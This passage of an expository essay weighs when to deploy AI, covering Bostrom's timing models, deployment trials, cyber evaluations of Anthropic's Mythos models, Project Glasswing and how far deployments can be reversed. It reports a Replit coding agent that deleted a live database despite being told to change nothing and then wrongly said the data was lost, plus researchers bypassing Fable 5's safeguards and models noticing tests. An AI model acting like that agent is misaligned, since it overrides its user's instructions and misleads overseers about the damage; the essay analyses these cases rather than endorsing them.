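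| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
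| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. The formula gives 31.4, as a reader who recalculated the table pointed out.)

Delays are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. Delays are longest when risk is high and progress is slow but useful.

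These results assume that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years of life today, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97% to about 44%. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching. If research instead removes 1% of the risk each year, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

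Bostrom also considers the quality of life and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. One version combines 3% discounting, life that is twice as good after a successful launch, and moderate risk aversion, and its delays resemble those in the table. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the best delay is 1.1 years when the initial risk is 20% and 8.4 years when it is 50%. Even with their risk aversion, people would then accept an 18% chance that everyone dies in the first case and a 21% chance in the second.

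### Pausing after the system exists

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Until someone builds a superintelligent system, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once one exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to produce a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

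In the main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. Research therefore removes nearly half of the risk in the first 1.3 years and, at the 5% rate, less than a quarter of the remaining risk over the next five.

A short pause after building the system is therefore often best. If the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then, the best pause is 3.6 months when today's risk is 5%, about 9 months when it is 20%, and 1.3 years when it is 50%. Many of Bostrom's results are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where the assumed rate of progress drops. The recommended pause therefore depends largely on how long the burst of progress lasts, which nobody has measured.

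If the decision-maker can also speed up development, it may be best to reach the burst sooner. In the same scenario with a 20% risk today, the best plan is to obtain the system immediately, rather than in five years, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan depends on developers being willing to stop after they have built something very valuable, and on the unfinished system doing no harm while they study it.

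The last model adds uncertainty about the system. When the system is ready, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developers do not know which. They run a test each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth. The probability that the system fails the test equals its current risk, so even a very dangerous system sometimes passes.

Just before the first test, the average risk is 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers it to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is therefore a rule for when to launch given the results so far, rather than a fixed launch date. Under this rule, developers launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures.

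Bostrom compares this rule with the best fixed pause. If the system is available now and research later slows to 5% a year, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If research slows only to 10% a year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The decision-maker is better off in both cases, because safe systems launch sooner and dangerous ones later. Bostrom notes that tests have this benefit only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

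This makes Bostrom's approach closer to that of Arrow, Fisher and Henry than the surgery analogy suggests. In both, information that arrives before an irreversible step has value. But in Bostrom's model, people die while they wait for that information, and much of it becomes available only after someone has built the system.

### What the timing models leave out

*Full speed ahead!* is a response to Bostrom by Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk. Häggström objects most strongly to the exclusion of future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier arguments for preventing human extinction. Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving room for denial, because Bostrom can tell anyone who calls the conclusions reckless that these are merely what the person-affecting perspective implies.

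In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defended the paper's use of a person-affecting perspective. He said he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but that it may deserve some weight in a more complex moral view. He argued that if ethics is complicated, it can help to examine one part at a time, as his earlier papers did with the impersonal perspective.

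Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this part of the argument determines the answer. If only the lives of existing people matter, and only AI can greatly extend them, a large gamble unsurprisingly looks worthwhile. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom responded that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might exist in the distant future. Habryka accepted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

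Habryka's distinction changes the numbers a lot. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the delays assuming people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% of the risk removed each year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Average remaining life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch, according to Bostrom's formulas, falls from about 19% to 6%. A small concern for future generations is therefore enough to overturn the advice to hurry. However, the loss would be very uneven, since about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those 11 years.

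Counting future generations does not always justify a very long delay, because another disaster could end humanity during the wait. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger of deploying a superintelligent system against other threats it could help prevent. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly reduction in deployment risk falls to the yearly risk from those other threats. If they have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and research removes a tenth of the remaining deployment risk each year, the wait should end when the deployment risk is about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Those risks are still far below what existing people would accept in Bostrom's analysis, and Binder likewise found that selfish decision-makers would gamble more.

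The models also replace people's preferences with a measure of how long and how well they live. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, noted in the forum discussion that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. Nothing similar offsets a wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom set aside with the other questions about extinction.

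Nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström would require consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as an analysis of an operation can inform the patient. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it also means that the calculation cannot justify a launch by a company or government that has not asked anyone for consent.

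Another problem is that the simple model measures only average life expectancy, not how years of life are distributed. One commenter observed that the 97% threshold would be the same if a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, an exchange hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom agreed that it would therefore be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. People's interests differ in the later models too. Those who are old or seriously ill have less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a delay, while young and healthy people have more time to wait for better odds.

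Finally, the status quo may improve without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer wait. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone a launch for 50 years. A commenter objected that Bostrom calculates the effect of such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has made slow progress and that new treatments would take time to reach enough people to matter worldwide. The case for hurrying is weak here, because AI well short of superintelligence might speed up the same research.

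Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls the timing and partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. But his models show that the value of a delay depends on whether research is making a launch safer. If it is, waiting is often the better choice, sometimes for many years. Otherwise, people go on dying during the delay and the eventual launch is no safer.

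### Driverless cars

Human driving is a more ordinary example of a harmful status quo. Road crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, and human error contributes to most of them. Should regulators allow driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, or wait until they are nearly perfect?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, under many combinations of assumptions about how quickly the technology would spread and improve. They found that allowing the cars early could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over 30 years.

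Most of that benefit comes from later improvement. If driverless cars replaced every human driver tomorrow but stayed only 10% safer, they would save about 4,000 lives a year, or 120,000 over 30 years. Saving more lives requires the cars to keep improving after release. There is also a real danger that early release will provoke a backlash that delays the better cars and reduces the benefit. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

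The forecast was also too optimistic about the technology. Its scenarios had driverless cars going on sale from about 2020, but today's driverless services are mainly taxis in a limited number of cities. The delay was mainly due to companies taking longer than they expected to make the cars work, rather than to regulation, so it would be wrong to blame caution for all the lives counted as lost in the 2017 scenarios.

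Crash data now support one part of the argument. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, examined 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. By this measure, the cars had passed the 75% improvement that Kalra and Groves treated as nearly perfect.

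The evidence on deaths is much thinner. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had no more than one over the distance in the study. The cars also drove mostly on city streets in places Waymo had chosen, so the study provides little evidence about rural roads or winter storms. But if the reduction in serious injuries carried over to deaths, replacing human drivers for a tenth of American driving would save around 3,400 lives a year. A regulator who keeps such cars off suitable roads until they are perfect would be waiting too long, and the deaths in the meantime would be irreversible.

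## The case for limited trials when only use can teach

Waiting for information makes sense only if the information will come. Research may show whether the laboratory's agent misses a class of security flaw, but it may not show how the engineers will behave once an agent is checking their work. They may grow careless, or learn to write code that the agent approves without much scrutiny. The laboratory can learn such things only by using the agent, at least on some scale, so this is called **dependent learning**.

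In the second half of the 1984 article that Fisher and Hanemann criticised, Freeman modelled a planner who can learn what developing a piece of land will lead to only by developing some of it. Miller and Lad independently did the same that year. A planner who develops none of the land learns nothing, so waiting has no quasi-option value. As Attanasi and Montesano (2010) summarise the result in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, the planner should develop at least a small part of the land straight away.

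Freeman also assumed that even the slightest development reveals everything. Under that assumption, the planner should either develop all the land now or develop the smallest possible amount and use the result to decide about the rest.

Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic but asked whether development is the only way to get the information. It may be when the uncertainty is about the benefits of development. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But most disputes over conservation concern what development would destroy, and Fisher and Hanemann expected that people could learn about that without development.

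How much the company should develop depends on how much information each new well adds. If the first well reveals nearly everything, the company should drill only one. If each new well adds about as much information as the last, the best number may be anywhere from one well to a fully developed field.

### A trial in the deployment example

In the earlier example, the agent brings the laboratory 10 in the first period and then either a gain of 50 (probability 0.6) or a loss of 60 (probability 0.4). The laboratory cannot undo the deployment. Now suppose that no research can show which kind of agent it has. Waiting is then worth 6 and full deployment 16.

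The laboratory could instead give the agent a share s of the code changes. It earns 10s in the first period and discovers whether the agent is good. If so, it gives the agent all the changes and gains 50. If not, it goes no further, but it is stuck with the trial and loses 60s. The trial is therefore worth

10s + (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 60s) = 30 − 14s

or 28.6 when the agent reviews a tenth of the changes. The smaller the trial, the closer its value comes to 30, which is what waiting would be worth if free and perfect research were on its way.

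Here dependent learning leads the laboratory to do less now, although people usually cite it as a reason to do more. Without the option of a trial, the laboratory would have deployed the agent everywhere. Attanasi and Montesano found the same effect in a model where the chance of learning rises with the amount of land developed, as when a company drills deeper for oil. They call the gain from such learning the "testing value", and it often leads the planner to develop only part of the land. To their surprise, the testing value grows when outside research might also settle the question. A small trial leaves most of the land untouched, so the planner can still act on the results of that research.

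The figure of 28.6 depends on some generous assumptions. One is that even a tiny trial exposes a bad agent. Suppose that a bad agent gives itself away only when it meets a rare kind of fault, and let p be the chance that this happens during the trial. If nothing goes wrong, the laboratory extends the agent to all its code, since it would have deployed the agent even without a trial. The trial is then worth

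6 + 10s + 24p(1 − s)

where the last term is the expected loss that the laboratory avoids by finding out in time. The table assumes that the rare faults turn up at random.

| Rare faults in all the code during the first period (average) | Chance that a one-tenth trial exposes a bad agent | Value of a one-tenth trial | Best share for the trial | Value at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 10.9 | 58% | 18.7 |
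| 10 | 63% | 20.7 | 27% | 25.0 |
| 50 | 99% | 28.5 | 9% | 28.5 |

With only two such faults, a one-tenth trial is worse than deploying the agent everywhere, and the best trial covers more than half of the code, which is too large to call limited. The laboratory could instead run a small trial for longer, but it would wait longer for the gains from a good agent.

Another assumption is that a trial on a tenth of the code does a tenth of the harm. If a single missed fault can expose the whole customer database, a bad agent causes a loss of 60 however little code it reviews. The trial is then worth 7, compared with 16 for full deployment. If the loss were 100 instead of 60, the trial would be worth −9 and the laboratory should keep its engineers.

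A trial's results may also not carry over to full deployment. Engineers who volunteer may be unusually careful, and attackers may ignore a system that few people use. If the trial's result is right 70% of the time, the trial is worth 14.0, less than full deployment. The break-even accuracy is about 74%, the same as for research in the earlier version of the example, because the value of a trial is a weighted average of the value of research with the same accuracy and the value of full deployment.

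### Gans's model of learning from adoption

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies dependent learning to AI across a whole economy. It is partly a reply to Acemoglu and Lensman. Gans calls the independent learning in their model "lab learning" and contrasts it with "learning by doing".

In the model, a planner chooses how much of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. If AI turns out to be harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering the harm after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so a planner who allows adoption in half of the economy has a 50% chance of finding out.

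If the planner can reverse adoption, the best choice is all or nothing. Let μ be the probability that AI is harmful and δ the weight the planner gives to the second period. Full adoption is worthwhile if

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The third is the expected benefit in the second, when the planner will keep AI only if it has proved harmless. Suppose that the damage is twice the benefit and δ is 0.9. A planner who could not learn would adopt AI only if μ were below 50%. Learning raises the limit to about 66%, so the planner should accept an expected loss in the first period to get the information. (The formula for this limit in Gans's manuscript has a sign error. The figure here comes from the condition above.)

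When adoption is irreversible, it has the same advantage as before, but the planner is stuck with whatever has already adopted AI. Putting the same numbers into the model gives these shares for the first period:

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 52% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
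| 60% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Learning by doing therefore slows adoption by a planner who is optimistic about AI and can speed up adoption by one who is mildly pessimistic. In the model, lab learning never speeds up adoption. It makes no difference to reversible adoption, and it can delay irreversible adoption by an optimist.

Gans concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption. The table shows how much this conclusion depends on being able to reverse adoption. It also depends on the assumption that the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development. But in the model, adoption in a tenth of the economy would miss a real harm nine times out of ten, so small experiments are a good policy only if they detect harm far more often than the model assumes.

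Whether a limited trial reveals a harm depends on the kind of harm. Gans argues that a system's direct effects are easier to detect in a laboratory than the effects of people adapting to it. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everybody uses it. A small trial could miss that too, because the harm comes from widespread use.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must first test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After a sandbox trial, the regulator uses the results to approve a public release or withdraw the algorithm. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what each developer expects.

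### Pilots inside companies

A trial can also make a company better at using AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices. If a company deploys AI now, it pays the full cost and starts earning, but its system will capture only part of any later improvement in the technology. If it waits, it pays nothing now and can buy something better later. If it runs a pilot, it pays a smaller cost and earns nothing yet, but it can still decide not to deploy, and its staff learn useful things for later, such as how to prepare the company's data and which cases need human judgement.

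A pilot is better than waiting if it adds more to the expected value of the later decision than it costs. In one of Tewari's examples, the company expects AI to become 1.8 times as capable, and a system installed now would gain a fifth of the improvement. The pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014, and deploying now is worth −0.098. If the company could build a system that was easier to upgrade and gained four-fifths of the improvement, deploying now would be worth 0.358, making it the best choice.

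Faster progress can strengthen the case for a pilot more than the case for deployment. If the company expects AI to become 2.4 times as capable, and its system would again gain only a fifth of the improvement, the pilot is worth 0.726 and deployment only 0.016. Similarly, greater uncertainty about progress makes waiting and pilots more valuable, because the company can decline to deploy if the technology isn't good enough, but it doesn't change the average value of deploying now.

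These numbers are illustrative, and they favor pilots. Tewari assumes that a pilot increases the company's ability to use AI by half, for 6% of the cost of full deployment. The model also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company, so the most the company can lose on a failed pilot is what the pilot cost. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI and business software, and discloses holding investments whose value the subject may affect. Advice to start experimenting now suits such an investor, but Tewari also warns that a polished demonstration is worth little if the company learns nothing from it that will outlast the current AI model. Tewari adds that a company should decide in advance which results would lead it to deploy and which to stop.

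### What tests reveal before release

Fisher and Hanemann's questions apply to AI laboratories too. Evaluators can learn a lot about a model without releasing it, and Bostrom's burst of safety research after a system is built relies on this. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025.

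The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It planned tests with better defences, which might provide the missing information without a release.

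Tests can also understate what a model can do. Mythos Preview at first failed the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, reports that the model later finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI also found that some early evaluations had used a weaker version of the model than the one Anthropic gave its partners, which led some people to think Mythos Preview was no better than a rival from OpenAI.

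Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was released in June. According to its system card, as quoted by Epoch AI, its cyber skills are only modestly better than Mythos Preview's but far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8's. On a test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Such tests measure skill better than they measure conduct, because newer models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

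Testing the model alone also leaves out the people who will have to deal with its output. This was the main lesson of the restricted release of Mythos Preview.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It offered the model to selected organisations instead, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The participants listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to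 me*, written on the day of the announcement.

In May, Anthropic published an update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reporting that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

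Anthropic knew before the launch that the model could find flaws, because it had already found thousands. The greater surprise was how hard it was to get them fixed. A person had to confirm each flaw, report it and write a patch. Some maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. No test of the model's skill would have measured how much work they could take on.

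Anthropic has also scanned open-source projects itself, using Claude models. In May it gave totals for reports and patches, which the security project Openwall (2026) recorded, and it has since updated them on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
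| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but seven out of eight reports had still not led to a known patch. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be wrong.

The security company VulnCheck criticized these results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws since then. It also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them.

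Part of this criticism is unfair. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site that runs a smaller flaw-finding project, explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ended its article with an advertisement. The low number of attacks could mean either that the flaws were unimportant or that maintainers fixed the important ones in time, which was the purpose of the project.

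The complaint about maintainers is stronger. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source projects can request, partly because it lacked the staff to check everything its models found. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen described no security flaw, and he had confirmed only six, all of low severity.

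Anthropic's dashboard shows a much better figure, with 94.2% of reviewed findings confirmed as real. But outside security firms reviewed only 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and the confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

Other projects had better experiences than curl, which many people and AI tools had already searched for flaws. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports about radare2, a program for analysing other software, and finding no false alarms among them. But the reports were difficult to handle because pancake maintains radare2 alone, as a hobby. Mozilla patched 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser, but it had more than 100 developers to do the work. A pilot with well-staffed companies would therefore have created overly optimistic expectations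 for everyone else.

Glasswing also had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of its success was due to the new model. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners were spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in finding them is unclear. Anthropic could have learned more by giving some partners an older model and the same budget.

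The project also showed that limiting access does not limit harm in proportion. On the day of the announcement, a small group in a private online chat reportedly gained access to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of the company's past practices. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. David Lindner, a security executive, thought such a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A single intruder could have used the model against targets outside the trial.

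In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so a longer trial would have used up more of the defenders' head start.

Glasswing could not show whether it was safe to offer such a model to everyone, because that depended on safeguards against misuse, and the partners were defenders Anthropic had chosen because it trusted them. When Anthropic announced the expansion, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. (The US government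 soon forced Anthropic to withdraw the model for a few weeks.) Hired testers can try to defeat such safeguards before a release, but far more people will try afterwards.

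## How far an AI deployment can be undone

The case for waiting is strong only if deployment is hard to reverse, and how hard it is depends on the kind of deployment.

### Models on the developer's computers

Most people use large AI models over the internet. Each request goes to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can end access by refusing requests.

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two newly released models. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company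 had to disable the models for every customer to comply. Its older models kept running. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The withdrawal was fast but imprecise. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. The withdrawal also could not undo anything users had done with the models in the three days since their release, so someone who had used Fable 5 to write an attack would still have had the code.

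Users lost the newest models for 18 days, though they could still use Claude Opus 4.8. The order that led to this followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new filter that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of US organisations, so some foreign partners had to wait longer for a tool they used for defence.

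Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, which would mean that the withdrawal prevented little harm, but the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Competitors benefited either way. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model while Anthropic's models were offline, and Fortune (2026) quotes Angelopoulos of Arena, a company that ranks AI models, as saying that restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese one. A customer who moves to a downloadable model while another is unavailable may not switch back.

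### Users' resistance

The June withdrawal came before people could have grown dependent on Fable 5, but taking a model away later can be harder. After the relaunch, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions on 7 July and charge for it by use, because it was unsure it had enough computing power. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that an online backlash led the company to extend access to 12 July. Anthropic then extended it to 19 July, and later kept the model in its more expensive plans indefinitely. Subscribers to the cheaper plans got a one-time $100 credit but still had to pay by use.

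This was a dispute over price, and users' attachment to the model may have mattered less than the alternatives they had. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many because they preferred the older model's manner and some because they had formed a strong attachment to it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the protests delayed the retirement by about six months.

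### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off. Anyone can copy the weights, adapt the model and pass it on under another name. Alibaba counts over 170,000 models based on its Qwen family, according to The Wire China (2025).

Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that removing them from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In September, an American developer had reported that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The US government could take Mythos 5 offline in an evening, but neither the government nor Zhipu can recall the Chinese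 model.

Publishing weights fits the Arrow-Fisher-Henry argument better than any other kind of deployment. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can still publish the weights next year, but it cannot recall them once they are public. The argument is weaker if equally capable models are already public, because another release then removes few of the remaining choices.

A business that uses a published model can still stop using it, but how long that would take is in dispute. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the committees' warning that replacing Chinese models would take several years and billions of dollars if they become established. In their foreword, the two chairmen base this on earlier experience with Chinese hardware. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE network equipment, years after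 a House committee had warned against using it. The chairmen write that replacing AI models themselves "can take months of work."

Evidence from companies also suggests that undoing a deployment can take months. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but that it could abandon most of its other uses almost immediately. The company had an incentive to appear flexible because Congress was asking, but its estimate is specifically about AI.

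Removing the models from the whole economy could still take years, because many businesses do not know they have them. Anysphere built the flagship model of its Cursor coding platform on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

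Customers also benefit when a developer cannot reverse a release. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight, but a company running downloaded weights on its own servers can keep using them even if the developer changes its terms.

### An agent's single actions

Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) uses the term "consequential irreversibility" for digital actions whose legal, financial or other consequences spread through human institutions and cannot be undone. Li's examples include a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade.

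Whether an action is reversible often depends on the systems around the agent. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by returning the database to an earlier state. Without a stored copy, the same command would have destroyed the data permanently. Similarly, a bank can sometimes reverse a card payment, but nobody can force the return of a cryptocurrency transfer.

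Rare mistakes add up. Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 payments a day, and one in a million is both wrong and unrecoverable. Over a year, or 365,000 payments, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 31%. Holding each payment for a day so that someone can cancel it slows payments slightly but makes many of these mistakes reversible.

Li argues that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will commit too early because they ignore quasi-option value. This is a fair criticism of a system that makes each decision without considering later ones, but not of one that plans several steps ahead and accounts for what it may learn.

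### Dependence and lost skills

An organisation may be able to switch off an AI system but unable to do the work without it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models how this could happen in a large group of people who do the same job, with or without AI.

Each person has a skill s between 0 and 1, which is also the value of their unaided work. Work done with AI has the value b, whatever the person's skill. Skill grows with practice and shrinks with reliance on AI:

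ds/dt = λ(1 − s) when working unaided

ds/dt = −λs when using AI

From time to time, each person compares their results with those of a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the person switches with probability

1/2 + (β/2) × (colleague's result − own result)

Lambiotte sets λ, the rate at which skills adapt, at 0.2 for each interval between comparisons. If people compare results about once a week, skills take about five weeks to adapt. In this model, an expert who relies on AI keeps 37% of their skill after five weeks and 14% after ten.

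If everyone starts as an expert and one person tries AI, that person earns b while the others earn 1. AI therefore spreads only if b is greater than 1.

If everyone has used AI for so long that they have no skill left, and one person gives it up, that person's work is worth nothing at first, 0.18 after a week and 0.63 after five weeks. Few people who quit last that long, because colleagues who use AI are getting better results. Unaided work spreads only if each person who quits wins over more than one colleague, on average, before going back to AI. This happens when the quitter's average skill during the attempt exceeds b. With Lambiotte's values, that requires b to be below 0.32.

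When b is between 0.32 and 1, both ways of working can persist. If b is 0.6, a group of experts will keep working unaided, with work worth 1, while a group that depends on AI will stay with work worth 0.6. The second group would be better off if everyone relearned the job, but it is locked in because anyone who tries does worse at first.

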